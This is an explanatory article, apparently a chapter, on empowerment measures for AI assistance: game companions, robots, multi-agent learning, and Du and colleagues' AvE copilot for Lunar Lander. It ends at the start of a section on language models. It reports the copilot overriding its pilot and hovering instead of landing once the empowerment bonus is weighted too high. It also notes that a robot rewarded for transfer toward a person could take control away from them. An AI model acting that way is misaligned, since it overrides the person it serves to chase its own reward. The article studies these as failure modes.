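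Every method so far searches for the best way of using the actions. Effective empowerment leaves out this search and counts only the information that the agent's actual behaviour produces. Suppose a person can press any of four buttons, each with a different result. The capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whatever the person does. Someone who presses all four equally often also has 2 bits of effective empowerment. Someone who presses one button 70% of the time and each of the others 10% has 1.36 bits, and someone who always presses the same button has none. For the same set of possible behaviours, effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity.

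Much of the later work on assistance uses the effective form for practical reasons. According to Ji and colleagues, nobody had previously maximised capacity at scale in continuous worlds with many variables, while researchers already had several working methods for the effective form. An assistant can also record what a person does and what follows, but it can hardly ask them to try every sequence of actions. Some assistants use quantities that take even less computation, such as the variance of sampled end states, or train a network to distinguish real pairs of action and outcome from mismatched ones.

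The effective measure also has an advantage over capacity, because it does not count control that a person cannot use, such as the control a piano offers someone who cannot play.

However, effective empowerment does not count options that a person values but rarely needs. A fire exit that nobody has used increases the capacity of the people in the building but not their effective empowerment, so an assistant that maximises effective empowerment would have no reason to keep the exit clear. The measure also rewards variety for its own sake, so a person who presses buttons at random scores higher than one who always presses the button they like.

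Using recorded behaviour also weakens the link between empowerment and causation. A person may react to something that the recorded state leaves out, such as a dark cloud that prompts them to carry an umbrella. Effective empowerment then includes the correlation between the umbrella and the rain, even though the umbrella has no influence on the rain.

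## What changes when two agents share an environment?

An agent's empowerment depends on everything between its actions and its later sensor readings. In the examples so far, this has meant walls, boxes, wiring and noise. A second agent in the same environment also becomes part of this channel. The probabilities p(s | a) then depend on what the second agent does, so calculating the first agent's empowerment requires knowing or assuming the second agent's policy.

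A person and a robot share a long, narrow corridor with cells numbered from 1 at its closed end. The person starts in cell 1 and the robot in cell 2, beside an alcove that only the robot can enter. At each of three steps, the person can go left, go right or stay, and they sense only their own cell. The table compares four ways the robot might behave.

| What the robot does | Cells where the person can end | Person's empowerment | Transfer from person to robot |
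|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in cell 2 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Enters the alcove before the person moves | 1 to 4 | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses a hidden coin to choose between these | 1, or 1 to 4 | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| Enters the alcove once the person bumps into it | 1 to 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bit |

All four cases start from the same positions, so the layout alone does not determine how much control the person has. The formula maximizes only over the person's actions and treats the robot's policy as fixed. In the coin case, ending in cell 1 could mean that the person chose to stay or that the robot was in the way. This ambiguity reduces the capacity below 1 bit, the average of the first two rows. A person who could see the coin before planning would have the full 1 bit on average.

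The last column shows *transfer empowerment*, the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's later states or sensors. Here it measures how much the person can determine the robot's position. The person has no influence over a robot that always blocks the corridor or one that always makes way, but can decide where the robot will stand if it responds to a bump. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore step aside at once, while one that maximised transfer empowerment from the person to itself would wait for the bump.

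### What one agent assumes about another

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, show that a robot's empowerment can depend on how it forecasts a person's behaviour. They simulated a robot that shuts down whenever a person is too close, and mapped its empowerment at every position in a room. Empowerment dropped to zero near the person. They then repeated the calculation, changing only the forecast to a more accurate one in which the person was heading for the upper left. The zone of zero empowerment moved, and the contrast between positions with high and low empowerment became sharper. A predictable person adds less noise to the robot's channel, so the robot can stay closer to them without losing control, especially on the side they are moving away from.

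A pessimistic forecast of another agent's actions can make a helper useless. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game in which characters can move, shoot or do nothing. The companion assumed that the human player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting it. Standing in the player's line of fire therefore lowered its expected empowerment, so it tended to keep away from the player it was meant to help.

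They corrected this with a "trust" rule. When the companion forecasts the player's actions, it ignores any that have more than a set probability of reducing the companion's empowerment to zero, which in this game means killing it. Guckelsberger and colleagues considered some coordination of this kind necessary for supportive behaviour. But the designers supplied this assumption; the companion did not learn it from watching the player, and it would poorly predict a player who did shoot companions.

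### Coupled empowerment maximisation

If an agent only maximises its own empowerment, it has no particular reason to help anyone. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore combined three quantities into a rule they call *coupled empowerment maximisation*. At each turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest value of

0.5 E(player) + 0.3 E(companion → player) + 0.2 E(companion).

Each E is an expected value because the companion has to average over what the player might do next. The first term is meant to protect the player and keep the companion out of their way. The second, transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensor, is meant to maintain *operational proximity*, which means keeping the companion where it can affect the player's situation. In this game that usually requires being nearby, but a companion that could only open doors from a control room would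 do better to stay there. The third term is meant to keep the companion alive and able to help later.

They tested the rule in several small scenarios, with a horizon of two steps.

In the first, an enemy is about to shoot the player and the companion is facing the enemy. The companion kills the enemy whenever the player's term has any weight. At first, this worked only if the horizon had more steps than the player had health points left. A wounded game character usually moves and shoots as well as a healthy one until it loses its last point, so a companion looking two steps ahead predicted no loss of control from a wound. The designers therefore made an injured character's actions fail more often. With two of three health points left, an action would succeed two times in three. Empowerment then fell gradually with each injury, and the companion defended the player earlier.

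The second scenario has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. Corridors offer few places to go, so a companion that considered only its own empowerment stayed in the middle of its room when the player left. With a weight of at least 0.3 on the transfer term, it followed the player through. The third scenario tested whether the companion would get in the player's way. Standing directly beside the player blocks one of their moves and lowers their empowerment, but the transfer term also keeps the companion from wandering off, so it stood diagonally next to the player.

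When enemies threatened both characters, the companion's behavior depended on the player's health. If the player could survive a shot, the companion saved itself, let the player take the wound, and then killed the player's attacker. The companion's own term has the smallest weight, but its death would also remove the transfer term, whereas a wound to the player only reduces the player's term. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save them.

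These scenarios show that a single rule can produce several kinds of helpful behaviour without separate instructions such as "follow the player" or "do not block doorways". Guckelsberger and colleagues designed each scenario to test one duty, found the weights by experiment, and judged the behaviour by watching it. They did not test the companion with human players, and they acknowledge that the same weights might not work in another game.

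*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) reverses the rule to build an adversary that minimises the player's empowerment while maximising its own. The adversary keeps the transfer term because an enemy also needs to be where it can affect the player. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents with this transfer term simply tended to stay near the player. Transfer from a helper to a person therefore measures the helper's ability to affect the person, whether the effect is good or bad.

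### A replacement for the three laws of robotics

Salge and Polani proposed a similar combination for real robots. They started from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, with earlier laws taking priority. They agreed with the aims but not with stating them in words, because lawyers argue over what counts as "harm", and a robot with different senses and a different body would find it even harder to interpret. They suggested three capacities that a robot could calculate instead, but did not claim that these made up a complete ethics.

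| Term | Role for the game companion | Role for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own empowerment | Protect the player, don't block them | Safety, in place of the first law |
| Transfer empowerment | From companion to player: stay where it can help | From human to robot: stay within reach and respond reliably, in place of the second law |
| The helper's own empowerment | Survive in order to help | Self-preservation, in place of the third law |

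They illustrated the first term with a laser that stops a person from crossing a room but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam, which let the person through. It fell when the robot stood right beside the person and obstructed them, and when the robot was far away, its exact position made no difference. The preference for blocking the laser was pronounced only when the person was close enough to cross. To calculate the person's empowerment, the robot must know what the person can do and sense. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term in training, adding people's empowerment to the objective of a robot that has to reach a target among them.

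Salge and Polani measure transfer empowerment from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, the reverse of the direction used in the game. One reason is that some of the influence passes through the receiving agent, which senses something and reacts. A robot on the receiving end can raise the channel's capacity by reacting more reliably, but it can't redesign a human's reactions, and the human should not have to adapt for the robot's sake.

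In one simulation, a robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was high in places with a clear line of sight, unless the robot was so close that its safety mechanism stopped it. The measure does not depend on which reaction goes with which movement. A robot that consistently went left when the person went right would do just as well as one that copied them. The person could then learn the pattern and use their movements as simple commands. But a consistent reaction may still be one the person doesn't want, so high transfer empowerment doesn't mean that the robot follows orders.

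Their other reason is that control over a shared variable is limited. In the simulation with the safety shutdown, transfer from the human to the robot was highest in a ring around the human, at the distance where a step towards the robot would switch it off. The robot's own empowerment began to fall at the same distance, as the human gained control over the robot's position and the robot lost it. Rewarding transfer in the other direction, from the robot to the human, could encourage the robot to take control away from the human. This danger also matters when deciding whether an assistant is guiding someone or manipulating them.

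Salge and Polani did not settle how to weigh the three terms. Under a strict order like Asimov's, the robot would always put human empowerment first, and since almost any action changes it slightly, the other terms would never count. They give the example of a robot that must choose between scratching one person and letting every robot on Earth be destroyed. They conjecture, but did not test, that a robot considering only human empowerment would choose sensibly over a long enough horizon, because people without robots would have fewer options later.

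How far the terms differ also depends on the sensors. If the person and the robot could both sense the whole world, the person's empowerment and the transfer from person to robot would be equal. The calculations are open-loop, although Salge and Polani regarded closed-loop sequences as important for a proper multi-agent measure. They presented their maps as proofs of principle, not as tests of a working robot.

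### Rewarding agents for reacting to each other

Transfer empowerment can also help agents that already share a goal. Agents that train together may learn to rely on each other's habits instead of watching what the others do, so their coordination breaks down when a partner behaves differently. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this by adding an empowerment bonus to the task reward.

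Their version of transfer runs from one agent's action to the other agent's next action:

E(k → j) = max I(action of k now; action of j at the next step).

Since agent j normally decides its own actions, agent k can affect them only through what j senses and how j's policy responds. If j ignores k, the measure is zero, even if k could physically push j around. The robot that steps into the alcove when bumped would score 1 bit on this measure too.

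This differs from the bonus that Jaques and colleagues proposed, which rewards the mutual information between the actions agents actually take. Once the agents have found a good routine, that bonus may reward them for departing from it. A capacity depends on what the agents could do, so they can repeat the same successful actions and keep a high score.

Measuring transfer between every pair of agents requires a lot of computation in large groups. Van der Heiden and colleagues used a proxy that requires less, *joint empowerment*, which is the capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state. Because it treats the group as a single agent, it does not show how control is divided among the members.

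They compared agents that received these bonuses with agents trained by MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent's learning uses what all the others observe. In the first task, a speaker that cannot move sends symbols to a listener, which must reach the right landmark. With three landmarks and three symbols, the transfer bonus made almost no difference. The listener succeeded in 91.1% of episodes with the bonus, compared with 92.0% for MADDPG. The harder version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that the speaker alone could see. The listener succeeded in 61.1% of these episodes with the bonus and 40.5% without it.

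In the second task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding.

| Method | Episodes in which all three succeeded | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Bonus for actual influence | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | 95.9% | 13.3% |

In a driving simulator with three cars, joint empowerment reduced the collision rate at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. Collisions probably fell in both tasks partly because agents close to a collision have little room to manoeuvre, which makes their joint empowerment low.

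In all three tasks, the shared reward set the goal, and the bonus only encouraged the agents to pursue it more responsively. The agents also worked with the partners they had trained with. Van der Heiden and colleagues left unfamiliar partners, including humans, for later work, although coping with a partner who changes is the main reason to want responsive agents.

### When each agent maximises its own empowerment

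Without a shared reward, whether agents help or hinder each other depends on how their channels overlap. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, one used by a person and the other by a robot, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. Each has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if the other leaves their switch alone. Both values are correct under their own assumptions, but the person and the robot can't both control the lamp independently at the same time. An agent's actions interfere with another's control when the other can't predict them. If the robot flips its switch at random, out of the person's sight, the person has no more control than when the electrician secretly reverses the wiring. If the robot flips it at noon every day and the person knows this, the person keeps the full bit.

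Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, asked when agents would gain from being together. They put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent moved one cell at a time, and a move failed if it would make their bodies overlap. The researchers varied the size of the bodies and how much each agent could sense of the other's position. As long as the agents could collide, more shared information meant higher empowerment. Larger bodies also raised empowerment, until they were so large that the agents obstructed each other most of the time.

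An obstacle can increase control here because the experiment measured general empowerment, which covers all starting positions at once. On this grid, an agent that starts anywhere with equal probability also ends anywhere with equal probability, whichever way it moves, so its final position carries no information about its action. Collisions make an agent that tries to go north more likely to end up just south of the other agent, and a sensor that registers both positions detects this. The effect was tiny, at less than 0.02 bits. An agent that knew its starting cell could tell its moves apart even on an empty grid, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that a drive for empowerment would bring agents together.

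Capdepuy and colleagues also studied larger groups on a crowded grid. They report that empowerment was highest at an intermediate point between freedom and mutual constraint, and that agents maximising potential information transfer produced many kinds of collective behaviour.

Shah and colleagues extended their linear-Gaussian method to several agents by treating them as users of an *interference channel*. Each agent sends a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions arrive there as additional noise. In the simplest case, in which two agents affect a reading equally strongly, the first has an empowerment of

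E₁ = ½ log₂ [ 1 + P₁ / (N + P₂) ],

where P₁ and P₂ are the agents' powers and N is the ordinary noise. With P₁ = 3 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit. A partner of equal power reduces this to 0.40 bits. A partner with a power of 15 reduces it to 0.12, while the stronger agent, which would have 2 bits alone, still has 1.12. In the full method, each agent in turn finds its best use of its power given what the others are doing, and the calculation repeats until none can improve its own value by changing alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

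The method was first applied to two pendulums with a motor at each hinge and an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent controlled one motor and sensed the angle of its own pendulum. If one motor was much stronger, its agent usually swung its pendulum up and held it there, and the tendon kept the weaker agent from doing the same. If the motors were similar, both pendulums could come up together. Each agent then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would, but neither was strong enough to dominate. The rule had no term that rewarded cooperation, and the agents cooperated because the same positions were good for both.

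In another version, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then came up over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which its agent could not have raised it alone. Shah and colleagues counted a pendulum as up if it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, so a pendulum counted as up was not always precisely balanced.

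Shah and colleagues' second system was a flock of 125 simulated agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With this tendency alone, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and average empowerment over heading fell steadily. When the agents also steered to maximise their own empowerment, the flock settled into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In earlier simulations with a related principle, by contrast, agents that tried to keep many different views open to them aligned and stayed together. Shah and colleagues suggest that the choice of sensor explains the difference, since the agents in their flock sensed only heading.

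The method makes two assumptions about the other agents. It calculates the noise from them as if they used their power to spread out their own outcomes as informatively as possible, but each agent chooses its next action as if the others will do nothing. Neither assumption describes how the agents actually behave, so their real policies need not be in equilibrium.

Shah and colleagues also tested a flock of 100 agents in which one maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised that agent's empowerment instead of their own. The favoured agent's empowerment rose. The others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction, while the favoured agent moved against the flock.

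## How did Du and colleagues turn empowerment into a way of assisting people?

In earlier work, the game companions, robots and pendulums that raised another agent's empowerment did so in simulation, with simulated partners. In *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), including Daniel Polani, tried the idea with people. They believed nobody had successfully used empowerment with real users before. They also compared it with the usual way of helping someone whose aims are unknown, which is to guess the aim and act on the guess.

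### The trouble with guessing

Goal inference starts from a list of goals that the person might have, with a probability for each. Whenever the person acts, the assistant updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

p(g | a) ∝ p(a | g) p(g).

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g before the action, and p(a | g) is how likely a person with that goal would be to take action a. Suppose a person in a hallway is equally likely to want the kitchen or the garden, and someone heading for the kitchen is three times as likely to step left as someone heading for the garden. If the person steps left, the odds become three to one in favor of the kitchen, and the assistant may open the kitchen door.

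A designer has to supply a list of goals and a model of how people with each goal behave. The models commonly assume that people choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random, so someone who takes a detour out of habit can mislead the assistant. If the list is very long, a few steps are not enough to distinguish between hundreds of possible goals. Omitting the true goal is worse, because Bayes' rule updates a goal's probability by multiplying it, so a missing goal's probability stays at zero whatever the person does.

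Du and colleagues illustrate their approach with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer their goal wrongly picks B and opens only that door. A robot that uses the person's empowerment instead calculates how many different places they could reach with each set of doors open. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens B and C. If the person can also stay where they are, they have three possible outcomes, or 1.58 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit when only B is open. Opening all four doors would also give 1.58 bits. The robot can choose these doors without knowing what the person wants, but it must know how large they are and where the doors lead.

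Du and colleagues also wanted the person to remain the one who acts. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Both get the person there, but a person who is carried has no active part in it. Du and colleagues expected that an assistant that raises the person's empowerment would clear the path.

### The assistant's reward

They trained their assistants by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The reward at each step is

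R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E(s_h),

where s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's.

R_original is an ordinary reward for things the assistant should do regardless of what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. E(s_h) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in their current state. The coefficient c_emp, which is zero or more, sets the weight of this estimate. When c_emp is zero, the assistant is an ordinary reinforcement learner.

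Ordinary reward and the person's empowerment are measured in different units, so c_emp converts between them. If it is 0.001, an assistant should give up one point of ordinary reward for anything more than a thousand units of empowerment. No theory determines the right value, so the designer has to find it by trial. Guckelsberger and colleagues had the same problem when weighting the three kinds of empowerment in their game companion. Du and colleagues kept only the person's own empowerment and added an ordinary reward to it.

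The assistant learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. For example, it might briefly stand in the person's way to reach an obstacle that it can remove. It has no separate model of how the person chooses, and treats the person's moves as part of how the world changes after it acts.

### A cheaper quantity for real-time use

Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long when a person is waiting for help, so Du and colleagues replaced E with a proxy in their study with people. They calculated the proxy as follows.

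1. Start a simulation from the current state.
2. Pick actions at random for T steps.
3. Record the state at the end.
4. Repeat this N times from the same starting state.
5. Put the recorded end states together and take the variance of the numbers. This is the bonus.

The procedure comes from earlier work by Salge, Glackin and Polani, who counted the different end states of sampled runs. Counting works on a grid, but in a continuous world almost no two runs end in exactly the same place, so Du and colleagues use variance to measure how far apart the end states are.

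Du and colleagues say that the proxy assumes homogeneous noise, meaning that chance disturbs every state equally, and a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that actions matter much more than chance. When these assumptions fail, the assistant's bonus can rise while the person's control falls. Suppose the random actions contribute 3 units to the variance and noise contributes 1. The bonus is 4, and the linear-Gaussian formula, with actions spread this widely, gives ½ log₂(4/1) = 1 bit of control. In a windier place, where noise contributes 9 units, the bonus triples to 12, but the formula gives only ½ log₂(12/9) = 0.21 bits, a loss of almost four fifths.

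A referee who reviewed *AvE* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, gave a more alarming example. A wheelchair with such an assistant might favor crossing in the middle of traffic over using a pedestrian crossing, because the proxy rewards a variety of outcomes. Crossing in traffic can end in many different ways, whereas the pedestrian crossing almost always leads to the other side of the road.

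Variance can mislead even without noise. If a person can end only at position 0 or position 10, and does so equally often, the variance is 25 and they have 1 bit of control. If they can end at any whole number from 0 to 10, again equally often, the variance is only 10, but they have 3.46 bits. Following the published pseudocode literally in step 5, by pooling the coordinates of each state, can also give a wrong result. Ten identical runs that all end at horizontal position 0 and height 10 would then have a variance of 25.

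The reviewers complained that the submitted paper never compared the proxy with true empowerment, so Du and colleagues added two comparisons. The first mapped the proxy's values across the states of a swinging pendulum. As in the known map of the pendulum's empowerment, the values were highest in the upright position and low wherever the pendulum had too little energy to swing over the top. The second comparison used the grid experiment described below. Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the proxy for later. One reviewer thought the proxy was so different from the original definition that it was a stretch to call the work an application of empowerment.

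### Capacity or effective empowerment?

Later papers disagree about which quantity Du and colleagues used. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) groups AvE with work on capacity, the highest empowerment that any behaviour could achieve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) state in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that AvE used effective empowerment, the mutual information under the agents' actual policies.

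The equations show that Du and colleagues at least define empowerment as a capacity. Like Klyubin and colleagues, they take a maximum over the ways of choosing the action sequence, and effective empowerment has no such maximum.

Du and colleagues' calculations differ slightly from the definition. On the grid, the assistant sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a world without chance, this equals the capacity, or falls slightly short if the sample misses some states. In the study with people, the assistant used the variance of random runs. This variance is not capacity, because nothing is maximised, or effective empowerment, because the random actions are not what the person would do. So Yang and colleagues' description fits neither the definition nor either calculation. The user study's results are evidence about empowerment only to the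 extent that this variance tracks it.

### Freeing a simulated person from blocks

In the first experiment, a simulated person moved greedily towards a goal on a grid, but blocks too heavy for them to move stood in the way. The assistant could move a block to any adjacent open space. It could see the person and the blocks, but not the goal.

Du and colleagues focused on starting positions that the person could not escape without help. In one set-up, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. In the other, the person stood in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. They ran 100 trials of each set-up with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

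They tested goal inference with a large list of every space on the grid and with small lists of two goals, which either included or omitted the true goal. For comparison, they ran an "oracle", an assistant that knew the goal. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, large list | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
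| Goal inference, small list with the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, small list without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Empowerment proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Oracle | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

With a short and correct list, goal inference was clearly the best method that was not given the goal in advance. In the centre, it got the person to the goal in little more than half the steps that the empowerment assistant needed. With a poor list, it often failed to get the person there at all. The average of 2.27 steps for the large list is misleadingly low because it leaves out the half of the trials in which the person never reached the goal.

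These failures all have the same cause. An assistant that is wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes moves a block onto the goal. The person walks to the neighbouring space and waits, since there is nowhere better to go. The assistant learns nothing new from this, so its probabilities don't change and it leaves the block there until time runs out.

The empowerment assistant has a reason to move a block right next to the person, because doing so gives the person somewhere else to go. Du and colleagues point out that a stuck goal-inferring assistant could escape by briefly switching to empowerment, and they suggest a hybrid of the two methods. The proxy ranks positions less accurately. It made the person take longer and occasionally left a block on the goal, which explains the 99% in the corner.

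The comparison is somewhat unfair to goal inference. The large list always contains the true goal, so the 50% failure rate in the centre comes from acting too boldly on an uncertain guess. An assistant should do better if it kept the same probabilities but avoided dropping blocks on spaces that might be goals. So should one that treated a person waiting beside a block as a hint. The paper describes the goal-inferring assistant in a single sentence, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how exactly it worked. The experiment shows one way goal inference can fail, but it doesn't measure how often a well-designed version would fail.

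The grid also suits empowerment. Another reviewer noted that the more places the person can reach, the more likely the goal is to be one of them, and the task's design almost guarantees this.

### A copilot for Lunar Lander

The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a simple video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags that appear at a random site. The player can fire a main engine and a left or right side thruster, which makes six combinations. The player fails if the lander crashes, flies off the screen or takes too long. People find the game very hard because the craft is fast and the controls are crude.

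This is a case of shared autonomy, since the person and the assistant steer the same craft. Du and colleagues started from a "copilot" that Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The copilot learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each possible action. An adjustable threshold sets how close to the best action the pilot's choice must be. If the choice meets the threshold, the copilot leaves it unchanged. If not, the copilot substitutes the action most similar to it that does.

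Reddy and colleagues designed their copilot not to take the best action every time, because people steer by watching what their own inputs do and steer worse if a copilot keeps ignoring them. The copilot needs no list of goals. It treats the pilot's input as another sensor reading and learns which actions tend to earn reward given that input. They tested it with 12 people playing Lunar Lander and four flying a real quadrotor drone.

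Du and colleagues gave the copilot a memory of the pilot's last 20 actions and added the empowerment bonus to its reward. To calculate the bonus, they ran ten random trajectories from each state and took the variance of the lander's final positions. They expected the bonus to favour slow, upright flight, which makes the lander easier to steer.

In this experiment, unlike in the general description of the method, R_original includes the reward for landing at the flags, although the copilot cannot see where they are. To earn that reward, the copilot has to work out from the pilot's inputs where the pilot wants to go, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that it implicitly tries to. A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that the result looks like a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance. The experiment therefore compares a copilot that guesses the pilot's goal with one that guesses and also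 receives the empowerment bonus, and does not test empowerment alone against guessing.

#### Simulated pilots

Before involving people, Du and colleagues tested the copilots with simulated pilots. They trained a good pilot that could see the flags and landed successfully 58.2% of the time by itself. They then impaired it in four ways and trained copilots with each impaired version for 500 games, with and without the bonus. The table gives the percentage of successful landings for each pilot with its best copilot, measured over 100 games and averaged over ten repetitions.

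| Pilot | Impairment | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | Moves only left or right, never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus made the largest difference for the Noisy pilot, which did worse with the ordinary copilot than with none. It did not help the Laggy pilot, whose landings fell by 1.1 percentage points, a difference too small to mean much. The Noop pilot does nothing, so it gives no clue about where the flags are. Its improvement from 5.9% to 9.7% must therefore come from safer flying rather than better guesses about the goal.

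These figures probably overstate the bonus's benefit somewhat, because Du and colleagues tried values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and used the one that worked best, 0.001, while a copilot without the bonus has no such setting to tune. Every combination still performed far worse than the unimpaired pilot.

#### Twenty human pilots

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each played 25 practice games and then 50 games with each copilot. The participants did not know how the copilots differed. The order of the copilots varied from person to person so that practice would not favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot and continued to learn while the participants played.

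Participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9 percentage points) and 33% with the bonus (standard deviation 7), a difference of about eight landings over 50 games. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the bonus had no effect.

This is the strongest result in the paper because each person tried both copilots, the gap is large, and nothing in the simulations suggested it would appear with copilots trained with the Laggy pilot. But the comparison includes no score for people flying alone, so it shows that the bonus improved this copilot but doesn't show how much either copilot helped. Two thirds of the games still ended without a successful landing.

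The recordings suggest how the bonus helped. Without it, the copilot sometimes took over and swung the lander left while the player was trying to go right, or let it come down too fast and crash. With it, the copilot slowed the craft and kept it level, which gave the player time to steer. Earlier shared-control systems often used special rules to achieve this steadiness. Du and colleagues specified no such rule, just as Klyubin and colleagues had given their controller no instruction to keep its pole upright.

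It is less clear whether the copilots adapted to individual players. Du and colleagues say they learned alongside each participant, but a reviewer doubted that 50 games could change them much after 500 games of training with a simulated pilot. Comparing them with copilots that had stopped learning would have answered this.

#### What the participants said

After playing, the participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Testing seven statements raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, so Du and colleagues also reported p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

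| Statement, shortened | Without bonus | With bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It did not assist enough | 3.45 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It assisted too much | 3.95 | 3.15 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
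| It increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The only difference that remains statistically significant after the correction is that participants found the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Their sense of control rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to chance. That is awkward for a method meant to give people more control, though with 20 participants, the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

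Even with the bonus, the average answer on whether the copilot overrode participants was 4.5, which is slight agreement. Participants commented that this copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters, though most could manage with this. When asked to compare the copilots on preference and success, they gave an average answer of 4.9, where 4 is neutral and higher answers favour the copilot with the bonus. The most common answer was 7, but the standard deviation was 2, so opinions differed widely.

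### The copilot that would not land

As Du and colleagues increased c_emp, the copilot did more to stabilise the lander. When c_emp was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the lander hovering, so it never landed. They report observing this but give no figures for how often it happened at each setting.

The reward gives the copilot a reason to hover. A lander in mid-air can drift in any direction, so random runs end far apart. Close to the ground, more of the runs end in nearly the same place, as one NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, and the bonus shrinks. Landing also ends the game, so the copilot stops receiving the bonus. If the copilot discounts future reward by 1% per step, a weighted bonus of 1 point per step is worth almost 100 points over a long game, so it would keep hovering rather than land immediately for 80 points.

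The bonus also doesn't reward the copilot for respecting the pilot's choices. As Du and colleagues describe the calculation, the random actions go directly to the lander, with no distinction between the pilot's inputs and the copilot's, so the bonus measures where the craft could go regardless of who is steering. A copilot that keeps the craft aloft while ignoring the pilot completely receives the full bonus, even though the pilot then has no control.

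At c_emp = 0.001, the landing reward was strong enough to prevent this. But that reward refers to the goal, so in this game the method still relied partly on the kind of information that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. Du and colleagues concluded that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer the goal accurately, and proposed studying combinations of empowerment and goal inference.

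The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper, despite its simple test domains and its assumptions about noise, and predicted that it would inspire further work. Researchers went on to use AvE as a baseline for testing later assistants, including on the same grid with more blocks.

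## Has empowerment-based assistance worked in larger tasks and with language models?

Du and colleagues' assistant needed a simulator to try random actions from the current state and see where they led. Ten random runs may be enough for a small spacecraft, but they cover almost none of the futures open to a person working in a kitchen, moving through a crowd or writing a computer program. Researchers have since looked for quantities that an assistant can learn by watching what people do and what happens next. They have mostly tested these with programs in place of people. An exception is a study in which 18 people wrote Python code with help from a language model.

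### Keeping another agent's choices open

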